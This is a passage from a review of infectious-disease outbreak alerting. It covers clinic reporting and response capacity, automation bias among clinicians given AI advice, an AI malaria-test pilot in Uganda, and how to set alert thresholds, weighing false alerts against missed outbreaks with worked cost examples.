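Clinic staff also didn't know what would follow a report. One clinic head reported a baby with suspected tetanus, and the baby died without anyone coming to investigate. The clinic head said there was no point in sending instant reports unless officials at higher levels took them seriously. A coordinator described reporting poisoning from mouldy food and waiting two weeks while the county did nothing. In these cases, people lost trust because others lacked the fuel or money to respond. A clinic worker who can't see that the coordinator has no fuel knows only that nobody came, and she may stop reporting even though the software worked correctly.

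One coordinator also raised doubts about accuracy, saying that clinics were texting about patients who did not meet the case definition. The ministry's surveillance unit supervised the interviewers, which may have made interviewees more polite about its system. The complaints about managers are therefore more convincing than the praise.

### People who read outbreak news

Central offices have different problems. In 2017, Hii, Chughtai and colleagues surveyed 91 people in Australia, the Pacific islands, Indonesia and Malaysia who used outbreak news in their work (*Epidemic intelligence needs of stakeholders in the Asia–Pacific region*, 2018). Eighty-five worked for a government, and 60 percent of all respondents received automated alerts.

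Respondents could choose several limitations of their sources. The most common was too little critical appraisal (42 percent), followed by too little time to read, watch or listen to the information (40 percent), too little information (32 percent), late information (30 percent) and too many sources to know which was best (26 percent). Both those who wanted more information and those who had no time for what they already received could benefit from someone else judging which reports mattered, because they would have less to read and more reason to believe it.

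No respondent is recorded as mentioning transport, probably because they read reports at a desk and the survey asked about the limitations of news sources. We can therefore conclude little about district officers from its results. The researchers designed the survey to guide development of their own outbreak-news service, Epi-watch, so it concentrated on problems a news service could fix.

Neither study covers alerts from AI. Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, at first ignored many of an AI tool's warnings about their own decisions, but those warnings concerned individual patients rather than outbreaks. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on AI surveillance in poorer countries, argues that researchers have concentrated on predictive accuracy and paid much less attention to whether health services can use the predictions.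 The obstacles it lists include poor connections, fragmented records and a shortage of technical skills. Most of these already affected mSOS, which needed only a basic text message. The review included no staff interviews, so it can identify likely obstacles but cannot show which ones matter most to the people receiving alerts.

### Matching the remedy to the reason

A more accurate model can greatly help an officer who can travel a little, but not one who cannot travel at all. In the invented district with 800 alerts a year, 21 of them real, an officer with fuel for two visits a week who chose alerts at random would find about three outbreaks a year. If better specificity cut the total to about 150 alerts, the same 104 visits would find about 14. A wasted trip matters more when fuel is scarcer, so accuracy and transport can partly substitute for each other.

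Sending fewer alerts without making them more accurate would not have the same effect. If the system dropped half of the 800 alerts at random, the officer would still find about three outbreaks, but about ten others would no longer trigger any alert. Which alerts remain matters in hospitals too. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that withdrew irrelevant drug warnings. Pharmacists there still overrode 86 percent of warnings afterward, down from 93 percent.

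More staff and money can keep responses high even when alert volume is high and accuracy is low, as in Beni. In Somalia, by contrast, verification rose and field investigations fell in 2020. Staff there may have had the resources for phone calls but not for journeys, or they may have ruled out more alerts by phone.

Surveillance records could distinguish these cases if officers recorded why they had not visited, choosing from options such as "ruled out by phone", "no time" and "no transport". Officers might not answer honestly if a supervisor would hold their doubts about an alert against them. In Kenya, where coordinators paid for their own phone credit to record a response, entries would probably be missing most often for the officers with the least money.

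## Over-reliance on alerts and on their absence

Staff can also trust a system too much. An officer may act on a wrong alert without checking it, for example by reporting a cholera outbreak because a text message named the disease. She may also stop looking for outbreaks because no alert has come. Researchers call the tendency behind both mistakes automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that following wrong advice is a commission error, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt is an omission error.

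Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in software that advises clinicians, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the two foundational reviews of the subject. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) systematically reviewed studies, mostly of clinical decision software, and documented how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. If the attention explanation is right, a nurse with a full waiting room may miss a cluster of rashes because she is busy and expects the software to flag it.

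Staff are supposed to verify an outbreak alert before anyone responds, which gives some protection against commission errors (acting on a wrong alert), but no rule requires them to check for outbreaks when no alert arrives. An analyst who stops halfway down a ranked list of reports makes the same kind of omission, but can still go back to the rest of the list.

At the invented prices used earlier, reaching a real outbreak a week late costs as much as 167 wasted visits. Commission errors cost much more if staff skip verification and start a vaccination campaign. Omission is probably the costlier error when a disease is new, because the system may have no case definition or threshold for it, and the delay can last until a clinician notices something unusual.

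### What silence can mean

Suppose three clinics have triggered no measles alert this week. Clinic A reported zero cases. Clinic B sent no report because its nurse is away. Clinic C reported six cases, but its alert threshold is ten, a number copied from a city hospital. The district's screen looks the same for all three, but the officer has good reason to be reassured only about Clinic A.

In the invented district, any weekly count has a 0.1 percent chance of containing the start of an outbreak. If the clinic has reported and the system sends no alert, that chance falls to about 0.02 percent, because the rule catches four outbreaks in five. If the clinic has not reported, the chance stays at 0.1 percent, or could be higher, since a clinic may stop reporting because it is full of sick people.

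The absence of an alert is also weak evidence against an outbreak when the detection rule performs poorly. The algorithm used in the Solomon Islands detected small outbreaks at a rate barely above its false alert rate. If the false alert rate is the share of outbreak-free weeks with an alert, a week without an alert lowered the odds of a small outbreak by only about 1 percent.

The Darfur pilot had a problem like Clinic B's. Its evaluators treated the absence of alerts as evidence against cholera, even though many reports were late or missing.

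Experience is a poor guide to whether the absence of an alert can be trusted. In the invented district, a system that never sent an alert would still be right in 99.9 percent of clinic-weeks, so an officer who judged it by how rarely the absence of an alert misled her would think it excellent. A screen that showed missing reports differently from reports of zero cases would reveal the problem at Clinic B, but someone would have to look at the counts to find the problem at Clinic C.

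### Clinicians who received wrong advice

The best controlled evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments in which clinicians judge individual patients, usually fictitious ones, with advice from AI. The researchers make some of the advice wrong and see which clinicians follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning and named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases. The group with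 error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent and named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of participants in a trial consulted ChatGPT. Since some doctors never looked at the advice, and half of the advice the others saw was sound, reading a wrong answer probably did more harm than the averages suggest. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* provides better evidence, from a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the participants' baseline.

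Nurses are closer to frontline surveillance staff than hospital doctors are. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study of 59 self-described registered nurses and 9 self-described physicians from a paid online panel. Each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and learned after each judgment whether the recommendation was correct. Participants accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones.

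Participants used some judgement. Their decisions were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if they had rejected every recommendation. Some might also have made the same mistakes unaided, because the study had no cases without AI. The gap between attitude and behaviour is more worrying for surveillance. Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. An officer might doubt an alert and still pass it on as real.

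Errors that researchers plant may differ from the ones an AI system makes by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a system's own errors. In the study, 46 physicians first answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

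The physicians also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions, but those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept it in only 8 of 23. This does not prove that the sources changed their minds, since physicians already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources generously. Still, an outbreak alert with a chart or a link to a news story could persuade health workers in the same way, even if the story is about last year's outbreak.

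### Experience and training

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either sound or wrong by at least 33 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

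| Participants | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, early stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both studies, but the advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the presumably more senior radiologists. One likely reason is that the residents could compare the estimate with a written description of the findings, while the radiologists had to interpret the images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Checking an outbreak alert or a silent clinic can take a day's travel, so experience may protect a district officer less than it protected the residents.

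The residents' results also include cases of false reassurance, the closest any of these trials came to testing an omission error. When the AI wrongly rated a cancer as lower risk, early-stage residents chose the right management in 48 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent when the estimate was sound. When it exaggerated the risk of a harmless finding, their accuracy was also 48 percent, down from 76 percent. This is weak evidence that false reassurance is worse than exaggerated risk, because each percentage comes from only 25 answers and a stated low risk is more persuasive than an absence of messages.

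Other studies found similar but smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. Lack of subject knowledge may matter as much as inexperience. In *Frontline Health Workers’ Perspectives*, a Kenyan interview study of a WHO app for skin diseases, staff reported knowing little dermatology, and one health worker described deferring entirely to the app's diagnoses. A village volunteer who has never seen measles is in a similar position.

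It is less clear whether training about AI helps. The Pakistani doctors still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of it, but the trial had no untrained group, which might have done even worse. Trained doctors can evidently still benefit from other measures. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

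### The Ugandan pilot

A pilot in four Ugandan districts, Mpigi, Moyo, Buikwe and Lira, is testing what happens when community health workers can see an AI tool's reading of a malaria rapid test. The workers are volunteers in Village Health Teams, which provide basic care. According to Medic (2025), the non-profit that runs the pilot with the health ministry, the tool reads photographs of the tests, so it produces data for fever surveillance but does not itself send outbreak alerts.

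During the first phase, which lasted four months, the AI interpreted each case but the workers could not see its answer. The news site iAfrica reported in August 2026 that a workshop at the end of the phase had found very high agreement between the AI and the workers. The organisers had published no agreement percentage, sample size or number of cases. In the second phase, which was due to last three months, the workers see the AI's interpretation alongside their own. No results had come out by early October.

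Hiding the AI's answer matters because workers who can see it may copy it. Suppose, for illustration, that workers and the AI agree on 90 of every 100 tests when the answer is hidden and on 98 when it is visible. The eight extra agreements probably come from workers deferring to the AI. If the answer were always visible, the organisers would see only the 98 and could mistake deference for accuracy.

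The two phases still cannot show whether the eight changes were improvements. That would require an independent reading of the same tests. Agreement in the first phase doesn't prove that the AI is accurate either, because the AI and the workers may make the same mistakes, though iAfrica treats its accuracy as settled. They may both misread faint lines, for example. In *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence* (2025), the same AI agreed strongly with a trained panel overall but did much worse on tests with faint lines. In *Accuracy of reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic test results in Uganda*, health workers reading tests without AI also agreed less with an expert panel when lines were faint.

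Results may also differ between phases because workers get better at reading tests with practice or because a new season brings different patients. Randomly choosing which workers see the answer would deal with both problems.

Health workers' deference to AI could affect outbreak alerts as well as individual patients. Workers who read tests for themselves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the district's counts. If they all copied the AI and it missed faint lines on a new brand of test, malaria counts would fall in every village at once, and a threshold rule would not trigger an alert. Seeing a good AI's answer could equally make the counts more accurate. In the Ugandan study without AI, health workers wrongly recorded tests as positive more often than as negative.

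The first phase also had missing supplies, poor connections and gaps in supervision. When test kits run out, the malaria count falls even if there is as much malaria as before, which puts the district in the same position as Clinic B.

### Whether fewer false alerts mean fewer checks

A common argument holds that cutting false alerts has a hidden cost, because people check a usually correct system less. Checking less can be sensible, though. Suppose a $2 phone call would expose any false alert and save a $60 visit. The call is worth making if

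(1 − PPV) × $60 > $2

which is true until about 97 percent of alerts are real. At a PPV of 2.6 percent, a call saves $58 on average before its own cost, and at 50 percent it still saves $30. An officer who stopped phoning at 50 percent would be over-relying on the system, but one who stopped at 99 percent would not. Outbreak alerts are so far below 97 percent that a large improvement in PPV would leave the reason for checking intact.

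People may not follow this arithmetic, and the evidence on what they do instead is mixed. Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and even very experienced radiologists then followed many of its wrong ones. But every participant saw those ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the later errors. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the AI was right less than half the time and participants still accepted half of its wrong recommendations, so a poor record did not make them check carefully enough.

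A trial with pathologists points the other way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and that adopting a wrong prediction made a pathologist's reading worse in 12. If accuracy by itself made people careless, the second number should have been higher. But the pathologists had the tissue images in front of them and knew that they were in a trial.

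*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 10 that described over-reliance or related biases. It also found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Removing errors would therefore plausibly raise trust, but Choudhury and colleagues' results show that trust and behaviour can differ. A proper test would randomly assign similar staff to systems with different false alert rates and compare how often they checked, but none of these studies did that.

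The case is somewhat stronger for over-reliance on silence. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the students with a perfect alarm had probably stopped watching the gauge, judging by how well they kept the target in place. That was a good strategy because their alarm never missed a failure. It would be a bad strategy for an officer whose ministry had raised the alert thresholds to reduce false alerts, because the system would also miss more outbreaks. Seeing fewer false alerts, she might reasonably trust the system more, even though its silence had become less reliable.

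## Setting alert thresholds

Raising an alert threshold cuts false alerts but makes a surveillance system miss more outbreaks or detect them later. No threshold prevents both false alerts and missed outbreaks, because ordinary variation can push a clinic's count as high as a small outbreak does.

In the hypothetical district, the detection rule has 80 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity. Suppose the health ministry raises the alert thresholds, so that sensitivity falls to 60 percent and specificity rises to 99.5 percent.

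| Per year | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 21 | 16 |
| False alerts | 779 | 130 |
| Missed outbreaks | 5 | 10 |
| PPV | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Staff would get about three alerts a week instead of 15, and one in nine would be real instead of one in 38. But the system would miss about five more outbreaks a year.

*A case-association cluster detection and visualisation tool* reports the same pattern with real data. It simulated surveillance for Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, with alerts for groups of linked cases. A minimum group size of two gave the best sensitivity, but it flagged hundreds of groups and more than 20 percent of alarms were false. With a minimum of five, under 2 percent were false, but sensitivity was below 60 percent. A minimum of three caught 88 percent of outbreaks of three or more cases, with 7.4 percent false alarms.

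Some outbreaks that a strict threshold seems to miss are only detected late, because a growing outbreak may pass it a week or two after it would have passed a looser one. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* therefore compares thresholds by the number of false alarms and the days from the start of an outbreak to the first alarm. It counts the delay as zero if a false alarm comes before the outbreak. This makes loose thresholds look faster than they would be in practice, because an officer who had already dismissed the alarm would not be ready for the outbreak.

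### Weighing missed outbreaks against wasted visits

The looser setting is better if

extra outbreaks detected × L > extra false alerts × C

As before, L is the loss that early action averts and C is the cost of an investigation.

In the district, the looser setting detects 5.2 more outbreaks a year and raises 649 more false alerts, so it is better only if a missed outbreak costs more than about 125 needless investigations. At the earlier figures of $10,000 per outbreak and $60 per visit, a missed outbreak costs as much as 167 visits, so the looser setting is better. It saves $52,000 more a year and costs $39,000 more in visits. If early action saved only $5,000 per outbreak, the stricter setting would be better.

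The ministry should lower an alert threshold only while the extra alerts are worth more than the visits to check them. The average value of all alerts can mislead a manager choosing a threshold. At $5,000 per outbreak, an average alert from the looser setting is worth $130, more than twice the cost of a visit. But only 0.8 percent of the alerts that the looser setting adds are real, so an added alert is worth about $40 on average, less than the cost of a visit.

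The best threshold also depends on how common outbreaks are. If they were half as common, the looser setting would add half as many real alerts and about the same number of false ones, so the number of extra false alerts per extra real one would double to about 250. An outbreak in the next district makes a local one more likely, so it can be a good reason to lower the limits for a while.

The costs and benefits of an alert threshold are easier to compare for livestock, which have a market price. *Integrating Novel Data Streams to Support Biosurveillance in Commercial Livestock Production Systems* (Gates, Holmstrom and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of Danish dairy cattle by Carpenter and colleagues. Outbreak detection could have prevented between 0.3 and 22.9 percent of abortions, depending on the alarm threshold. After the researchers counted the cost of responding to alarms, detection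 gave the cattle industry a significant financial benefit in few situations.

Studies of human disease often choose a threshold by an accuracy score instead. Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of outbreak*, simulated measles surveillance and picked the threshold with the highest average of sensitivity and PPV. Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, divided the number of correct alarms by the sum of correct alarms, false alarms and missed outbreaks. (They averaged two versions of this score, which count a run of false alarms differently.)

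In the invented district, the average of sensitivity and PPV favours the looser setting, at 41 percent against 35 percent for the stricter one. The other score, in its simple form, favours the stricter setting, at 10 percent against 3 percent. Neither score changes with how much harm an outbreak does, so neither can replace a judgement about consequences. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a complete optimisation would need explicit decisions about how many false alerts to accept for faster detection, and that each country will have to make its own.

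### When staff respond less to a looser system

The cost-weighted rule assumes that staff check every alert. If they don't, what matters is

outbreaks acted on = outbreaks detected × share of alerts that staff check

The stricter setting detects three-quarters as many outbreaks as the looser one. If staff are less than three-quarters as likely to check an alert from the looser setting as one from the stricter setting, they will act on fewer outbreaks with the looser one, even though it detects more. Most threshold rules don't account for how likely staff are to check alerts.

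The importance of the correction depends on why staff leave alerts unchecked. The table shows how many outbreaks staff act on per year under different assumptions, always assuming that they choose which alerts to check at random.

| Assumption | Share checked, looser / stricter | Acted on, looser | Acted on, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check everything, much as in Beni | 100% / 100% | 20.8 | 15.6 |
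| A mild cry-wolf effect | 46% / 50% | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| A strong cry-wolf effect | 60% / 90% | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Probability matching | 2.6% / 10.7% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Time for four visits a week | 26% / 100% | 5.4 | 15.6 |

The mild effect comes from Trainor and colleagues' tornado survey, in which the odds of taking action were about 18 percent lower for every ten-point rise in the share of false alarms. The looser setting raises that share by eight points, so if half of officers responded under the stricter setting, about 46 percent would respond under the looser one. That is about 92 percent of the stricter setting's response rate, well above the three-quarters mark. Applying tornado results to officers is a stretch, but if they reacted like this, their doubt alone would not justify the stricter setting, though a limit on visits easily would.

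Counting only outbreaks somewhat favours the looser system, because it leaves out the extra visits that system wastes. At $10,000 per outbreak and $60 per visit, the looser system would come out ahead only if staff checked its alerts at least 92 percent as often as the stricter system's. Under the mild effect, the two would be about level.

Assuming that officers choose alerts at random is probably too pessimistic, however. Staff in China's system for hand, foot and mouth disease seem to have chosen the more plausible alerts for field visits. If officers can do that, many of the alerts they ignore will be the extra ones from the lower threshold, so lowering it will cause them to miss fewer real outbreaks than the table suggests.

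Weather researchers have modeled how false alarms affect compliance. Under the usual rule, a forecaster issues a warning when the chance of severe weather exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed the rule so that the share of people who comply depends on the warning threshold, because the threshold affects how often warnings prove false. The threshold then affects the value of a forecast through people's response as well as through its accuracy.

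*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) takes a similar approach to floods, using a model in which a community's trust depends on the recent successes and failures of its warning system. In the model, more false alarms led to less preparation and more damage, which supports choosing a threshold that balances false alarms against missed floods. But in both studies the researchers built the loss of compliance into their models, so the size of the effect in a real district could be quite different.

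Some experimental evidence suggests that alert thresholds change behaviour. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots did a tracking task, similar to flying, while a display warned them about nearby aircraft. The experimenters varied the alert threshold. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the tracking task. An officer who ignores more alerts may likewise get more of her other work done, a benefit that counting outbreaks does not measure.

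A direct test of outbreak alert thresholds would randomly assign different thresholds to similar districts, then count the visits staff made and the outbreaks they found. None of these threshold studies did that with health workers.

### Six algorithms in a Berlin hospital

Infection-control doctors at the Charité, a Berlin hospital with more than 3,000 beds, look for outbreaks by reviewing laboratory results and visiting wards. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, Schröder, Peña Diaz and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could help. They took 14 outbreaks that staff had found in 2016 and 2017, grouped the laboratory data into 14-day periods, and ran six statistical algorithms, none of which used AI, on the data.

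Half of the outbreaks involved pathogens that were rare on the ward (found by the laboratory in no more than a third of the periods), and half involved common ones. An algorithm counted as detecting an outbreak only if it raised an alert in the outbreak's first period. For common pathogens, it also had to raise no alerts in at least half of the periods outside the outbreak.

| Algorithm | Rare pathogens, outbreaks detected (of 7) | Common pathogens, outbreaks detected (of 7) |
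|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction interval | 7 | 7 |
| Poisson prediction interval | 7 | 6 |
| Score prediction interval | 7 | 6 |
| EARS | 7 | 5 |
| Negative binomial CUSUM | 5 | 6 |
| Farrington | 7 | 1 |

Almost any method worked for rare pathogens, although the CUSUM missed one of the seven outbreaks and detected another more than a month late. These results don't account for false alerts, because the researchers treated every alert about a rare pathogen as worth having. Schröder and colleagues point out that no complicated analysis is needed when several patients on one ward have a rare organism, and that the software's benefit is its speed.

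For common pathogens, detection ranged from 14 to 100 percent, depending heavily on the limit set for false alerts. The Farrington method raised an alert at the start of six of the seven outbreaks, but in most of them it also raised alerts in more than half of the other periods. The method had performed well in other settings, but Schröder and colleagues suggest that it is unsuited to small outbreaks or to data without a seasonal pattern.

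The researchers introduced the 50 percent limit because they judged that too many false alerts would create more work than the detections were worth. The limit is still very lenient. A year has 26 periods, and a typical outbreak of a common pathogen lasted three, so an algorithm could pass with 11 false alerts a year for one pathogen on one ward. A team following 100 such combinations could get about 20 false alerts a week. At the same specificity, the invented district would have about 13,000 false alerts a year.

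The study could not measure specificity properly because nobody knows which outbreaks staff missed. It also replayed old data, so it doesn't show how the infection-control team would have responded. Schröder and colleagues recommend different settings for different wards and pathogens. For example, cancer wards keep readmitting patients who carry vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that resist an important antibiotic, so a cluster there is weaker evidence of an outbreak than the same cluster elsewhere.

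### COVID-19 warnings for US counties

The choice of threshold matters less when the data separate outbreaks from ordinary variation more clearly. Stolerman and colleagues tried to improve this separation for COVID-19 in 97 US counties between January 2020 and January 2022. They counted an outbreak as starting when each infected person was very probably infecting more than one other for at least two weeks. They used each county's first outbreak for training, which left 367 outbreaks for testing.

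Their simplest rule raised an alarm whenever a county's weekly cases rose. The most elaborate was a machine-learning method that combined data sources including Google searches for symptoms, Twitter posts, doctors' searches for medical information, phone mobility data and case counts. For each county, it selected the six signals that had best anticipated earlier outbreaks and raised an alarm when enough of them had recently increased.

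| Result | Rising cases only | Combined sources |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings, up to six weeks ahead | 337 (92%) | 254 (69%) |
| Warnings in the same week | 23 | 30 |
| Warnings up to two weeks late | 1 | 26 |
| No alarm | 6 | 57 |
| False alarms | 617 | 110 |

Combining sources cut false alarms by 82 percent but also cut early warnings by 83 percent. By the cost-weighted rule, the simple method would be better only if an early warning were worth more than about six needless responses. That might be true if the response were a phone call to local hospitals, but probably not if it were closing schools. The right threshold therefore depends on what staff should do when an alert comes.

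The simple method's 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds because cases nearly always rise in at least one of the six weeks before an outbreak. A rule that reacts to every rise will therefore almost always seem to have given early warning. An official could get the same information from the case count.

The false-alarm figures leave out alarms that preceded a rise in cases too small to count as an outbreak. Including them would bring the totals to 869 for the simple method and 146 for the combined one, so the combined method would still produce far fewer false alarms.

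Thresholds are also hard to set from so few outbreaks. In each county, the method had been trained on only one earlier outbreak when it was first tested. Its share of early warnings rose from 66 percent before December 2021 to 87 percent afterwards, when the Omicron variant was spreading. More training data may explain the improvement, but Omicron also caused unusually steep outbreaks, which may have been easier to anticipate. Stolerman and colleagues mention alarm fatigue and distrust as reasons to reduce false alarms, but did not measure how officials responded to the alarms.

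### Different limits for different diseases and places

WHO's manual for emergencies sets much lower thresholds for diseases that spread fast or do great harm. A single suspected case of measles, cholera, plague, acute flaccid paralysis or neonatal tetanus is enough to trigger an alert. For acute watery diarrhoea, the example threshold is five cases among people aged five or over in one place in one week. For malaria, which many clinics see every day, it is the median number of cases in the same period of the past five years, so an ordinary season would exceed it about half the time.

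The alert threshold for bacterial meningitis also varies with the population. It is three suspected cases a week in a population of 30,000 or more, two in a smaller one, and one in an overcrowded camp. These differences fit the cost-weighted rule, since infection can spread faster in a camp and delay does more harm there.

WHO recommends using a risk assessment to decide which diseases get a one-case threshold. It also recommends reviewing all thresholds periodically and adjusting them if alerts repeatedly turn out to be false when checked, as the Darfur team did. Such adjustments require a record of the result of each check.

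In event-based surveillance, the definition of what to report serves as the threshold. WHO contrasts a broad definition, "unusual death of any kind", with a stricter one that requires at least five people in one village, within two weeks, to have similar complaints and be too ill to walk. It suggests broad definitions for health workers and narrower ones for other reporters, because medical training helps health workers judge which unusual illnesses matter.

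Setting thresholds locally can sometimes reduce both missed outbreaks and false alarms. *Improving the Performance of Outbreak Detection Algorithms* divided counties in China's Shandong province into three groups by how much hand, foot and mouth disease they had, and chose a threshold for each group. Compared with one threshold for the whole province, this raised both sensitivity and specificity without slowing detection. The result comes from one disease, and a ministry would need data on enough past outbreaks in each group to choose the thresholds.

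A good threshold can also become outdated when testing changes, even if the disease does not. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, alerts went out when the average number of positive measles tests per day passed a threshold. When other causes of fever and rash were seven times as common as measles, the best threshold ranged from 1.7 to 18.7 positive tests a day, mostly because of differences in the share of patients tested. If a health ministry doubled its testing and kept the old threshold, staff would get more false alerts even if measles were no more common.

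When rashes from other causes came in waves, as rubella does, the simulated surveillance was about 90 percent accurate with perfect tests but no more than 80 percent accurate with tests as fallible as rapid tests. With a very large wave, rapid tests could leave the system permanently on alert, and no threshold fixed this because a wave of false positives looked too much like a measles outbreak.

### Limits based on how many alerts staff can check

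A ministry can also set limits according to staff time. If an officer in the invented district can make four visits a week, or 208 a year, the ministry could choose limits that let about 208 of the year's 26,000 weekly counts trigger an alert. The simplest method would be to score last year's counts with the detection rule, sort them by score and put the limit just below the 208th highest.

This would prevent the worst case in the compliance table, where an officer with time for four visits a week faces 15 alerts and finds only about five outbreaks a year. But a yearly average of four alerts a week might still mean ten in the first week of the rainy season, when the clinics are also busiest.

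A limit based on capacity can also hide a staff shortage. A district with half as many officers would get half as many alerts and miss more outbreaks, but it would still check every alert. The absence of an alert there would be weaker evidence that there is no outbreak than in a well-staffed district, though the screens in neither district would show this. The cost-weighted rule is a useful check because it estimates what the district loses by not having more staff. At $10,000 per outbreak, moving from the stricter to the looser setting is worth about $13,000 a year after paying for the extra visits, which supports hiring more staff.

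WHO calls the failure to invest in managing alerts a common mistake, and warns that overwhelmed staff may lose motivation and miss real events. It also advises limiting the number of sources that feed an event-based system to what staff can sort and verify. The workload varies widely among its examples. In the refugee camps of Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, the system produced about 100 alerts a week, most of which staff discarded as data-entry mistakes or cases that did not fit the definition. After Cyclone Winston in Fiji, a system based on health workers' reports produced 325 alerts in a year, and staff verified 88 percent. However, the manual's example thresholds depend on the disease and the population, not on how many people are available to check alerts.

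Some systems avoid a fixed limit by ranking alerts, so that staff work down the list as far as time allows.

### Two-stage alerts

A system can use a loose limit to decide which counts need a quick check, such as a phone call, and a stricter test to decide which need a visit. Suppose again that a $2 call rules out nine in ten false alerts and no real ones. With the looser setting, the district would make 800 calls and about 99 visits a year, for a total of about $7,500. The stricter setting without calls costs about $8,700 and finds five fewer outbreaks.

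That advantage depends on the quality of the calls. If they wrongly dismissed a quarter of real alerts, the looser system would lead to action on no more outbreaks than the stricter one. Callers could easily dismiss a real alert if a nurse can't get to the phone or plays down a cluster to avoid an inspection. Someone also has to make the calls, about 15 a week. If a central office made them, frontline staff would see far fewer false alerts, but its staff would have to deal with all of them.

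Another kind of second stage is to wait and see whether the count stays high. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* describes a system that raises an alarm only after the estimated probability of an outbreak has exceeded the threshold for a chosen number of days in a row. According to the paper, frequent false alarms are expensive and make the public distrust the system. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks*, a study of several countries in Asia and Latin America, compared rules that needed two, three or four weekly signals. Two or three performed best, and the researchers chose two because each extra signal delayed detection.

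If weekly false alerts were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the invented district's 779 a year to about 23. The real reduction would be smaller, because false alerts often come in runs. The delay could also cancel the benefit, because the district saves the $10,000 by reaching an outbreak a week earlier, and this rule always waits another week. Waiting makes more sense with daily data, where it delays the response by only a day.

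A system can alert immediately when a count is extreme and wait for more data only when the evidence is weak. Gates and colleagues describe a study that tested such a rule on 27 Californian poultry flocks with outbreaks of a mild form of bird flu in 2002. The rule raised an alert if deaths or egg production passed one limit on a single day or another limit on two consecutive days. With low limits, it caught every outbreak within seven days but raised more false alerts.

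Bédubourg and Le Strat suggest combining methods, because none of the 21 they tested was good enough alone. A sensitive method could prompt a phone call and a specific one an immediate visit, though they did not test this pairing.

Stolerman and colleagues propose a similar "yellow light" for readings close to the threshold. Their combined method raised no alarm for 57 outbreaks, but 47 of these followed a reading of at least 70 percent of the threshold, which the researchers call a soft warning. Treating those 47 as caught would leave only 10 missed outbreaks, but the researchers counted a near-threshold reading as a soft warning only if an outbreak followed. The study does not report how many such readings were not followed by an outbreak, so readers cannot tell how many false yellow lights an official would have had to check to catch those 47.

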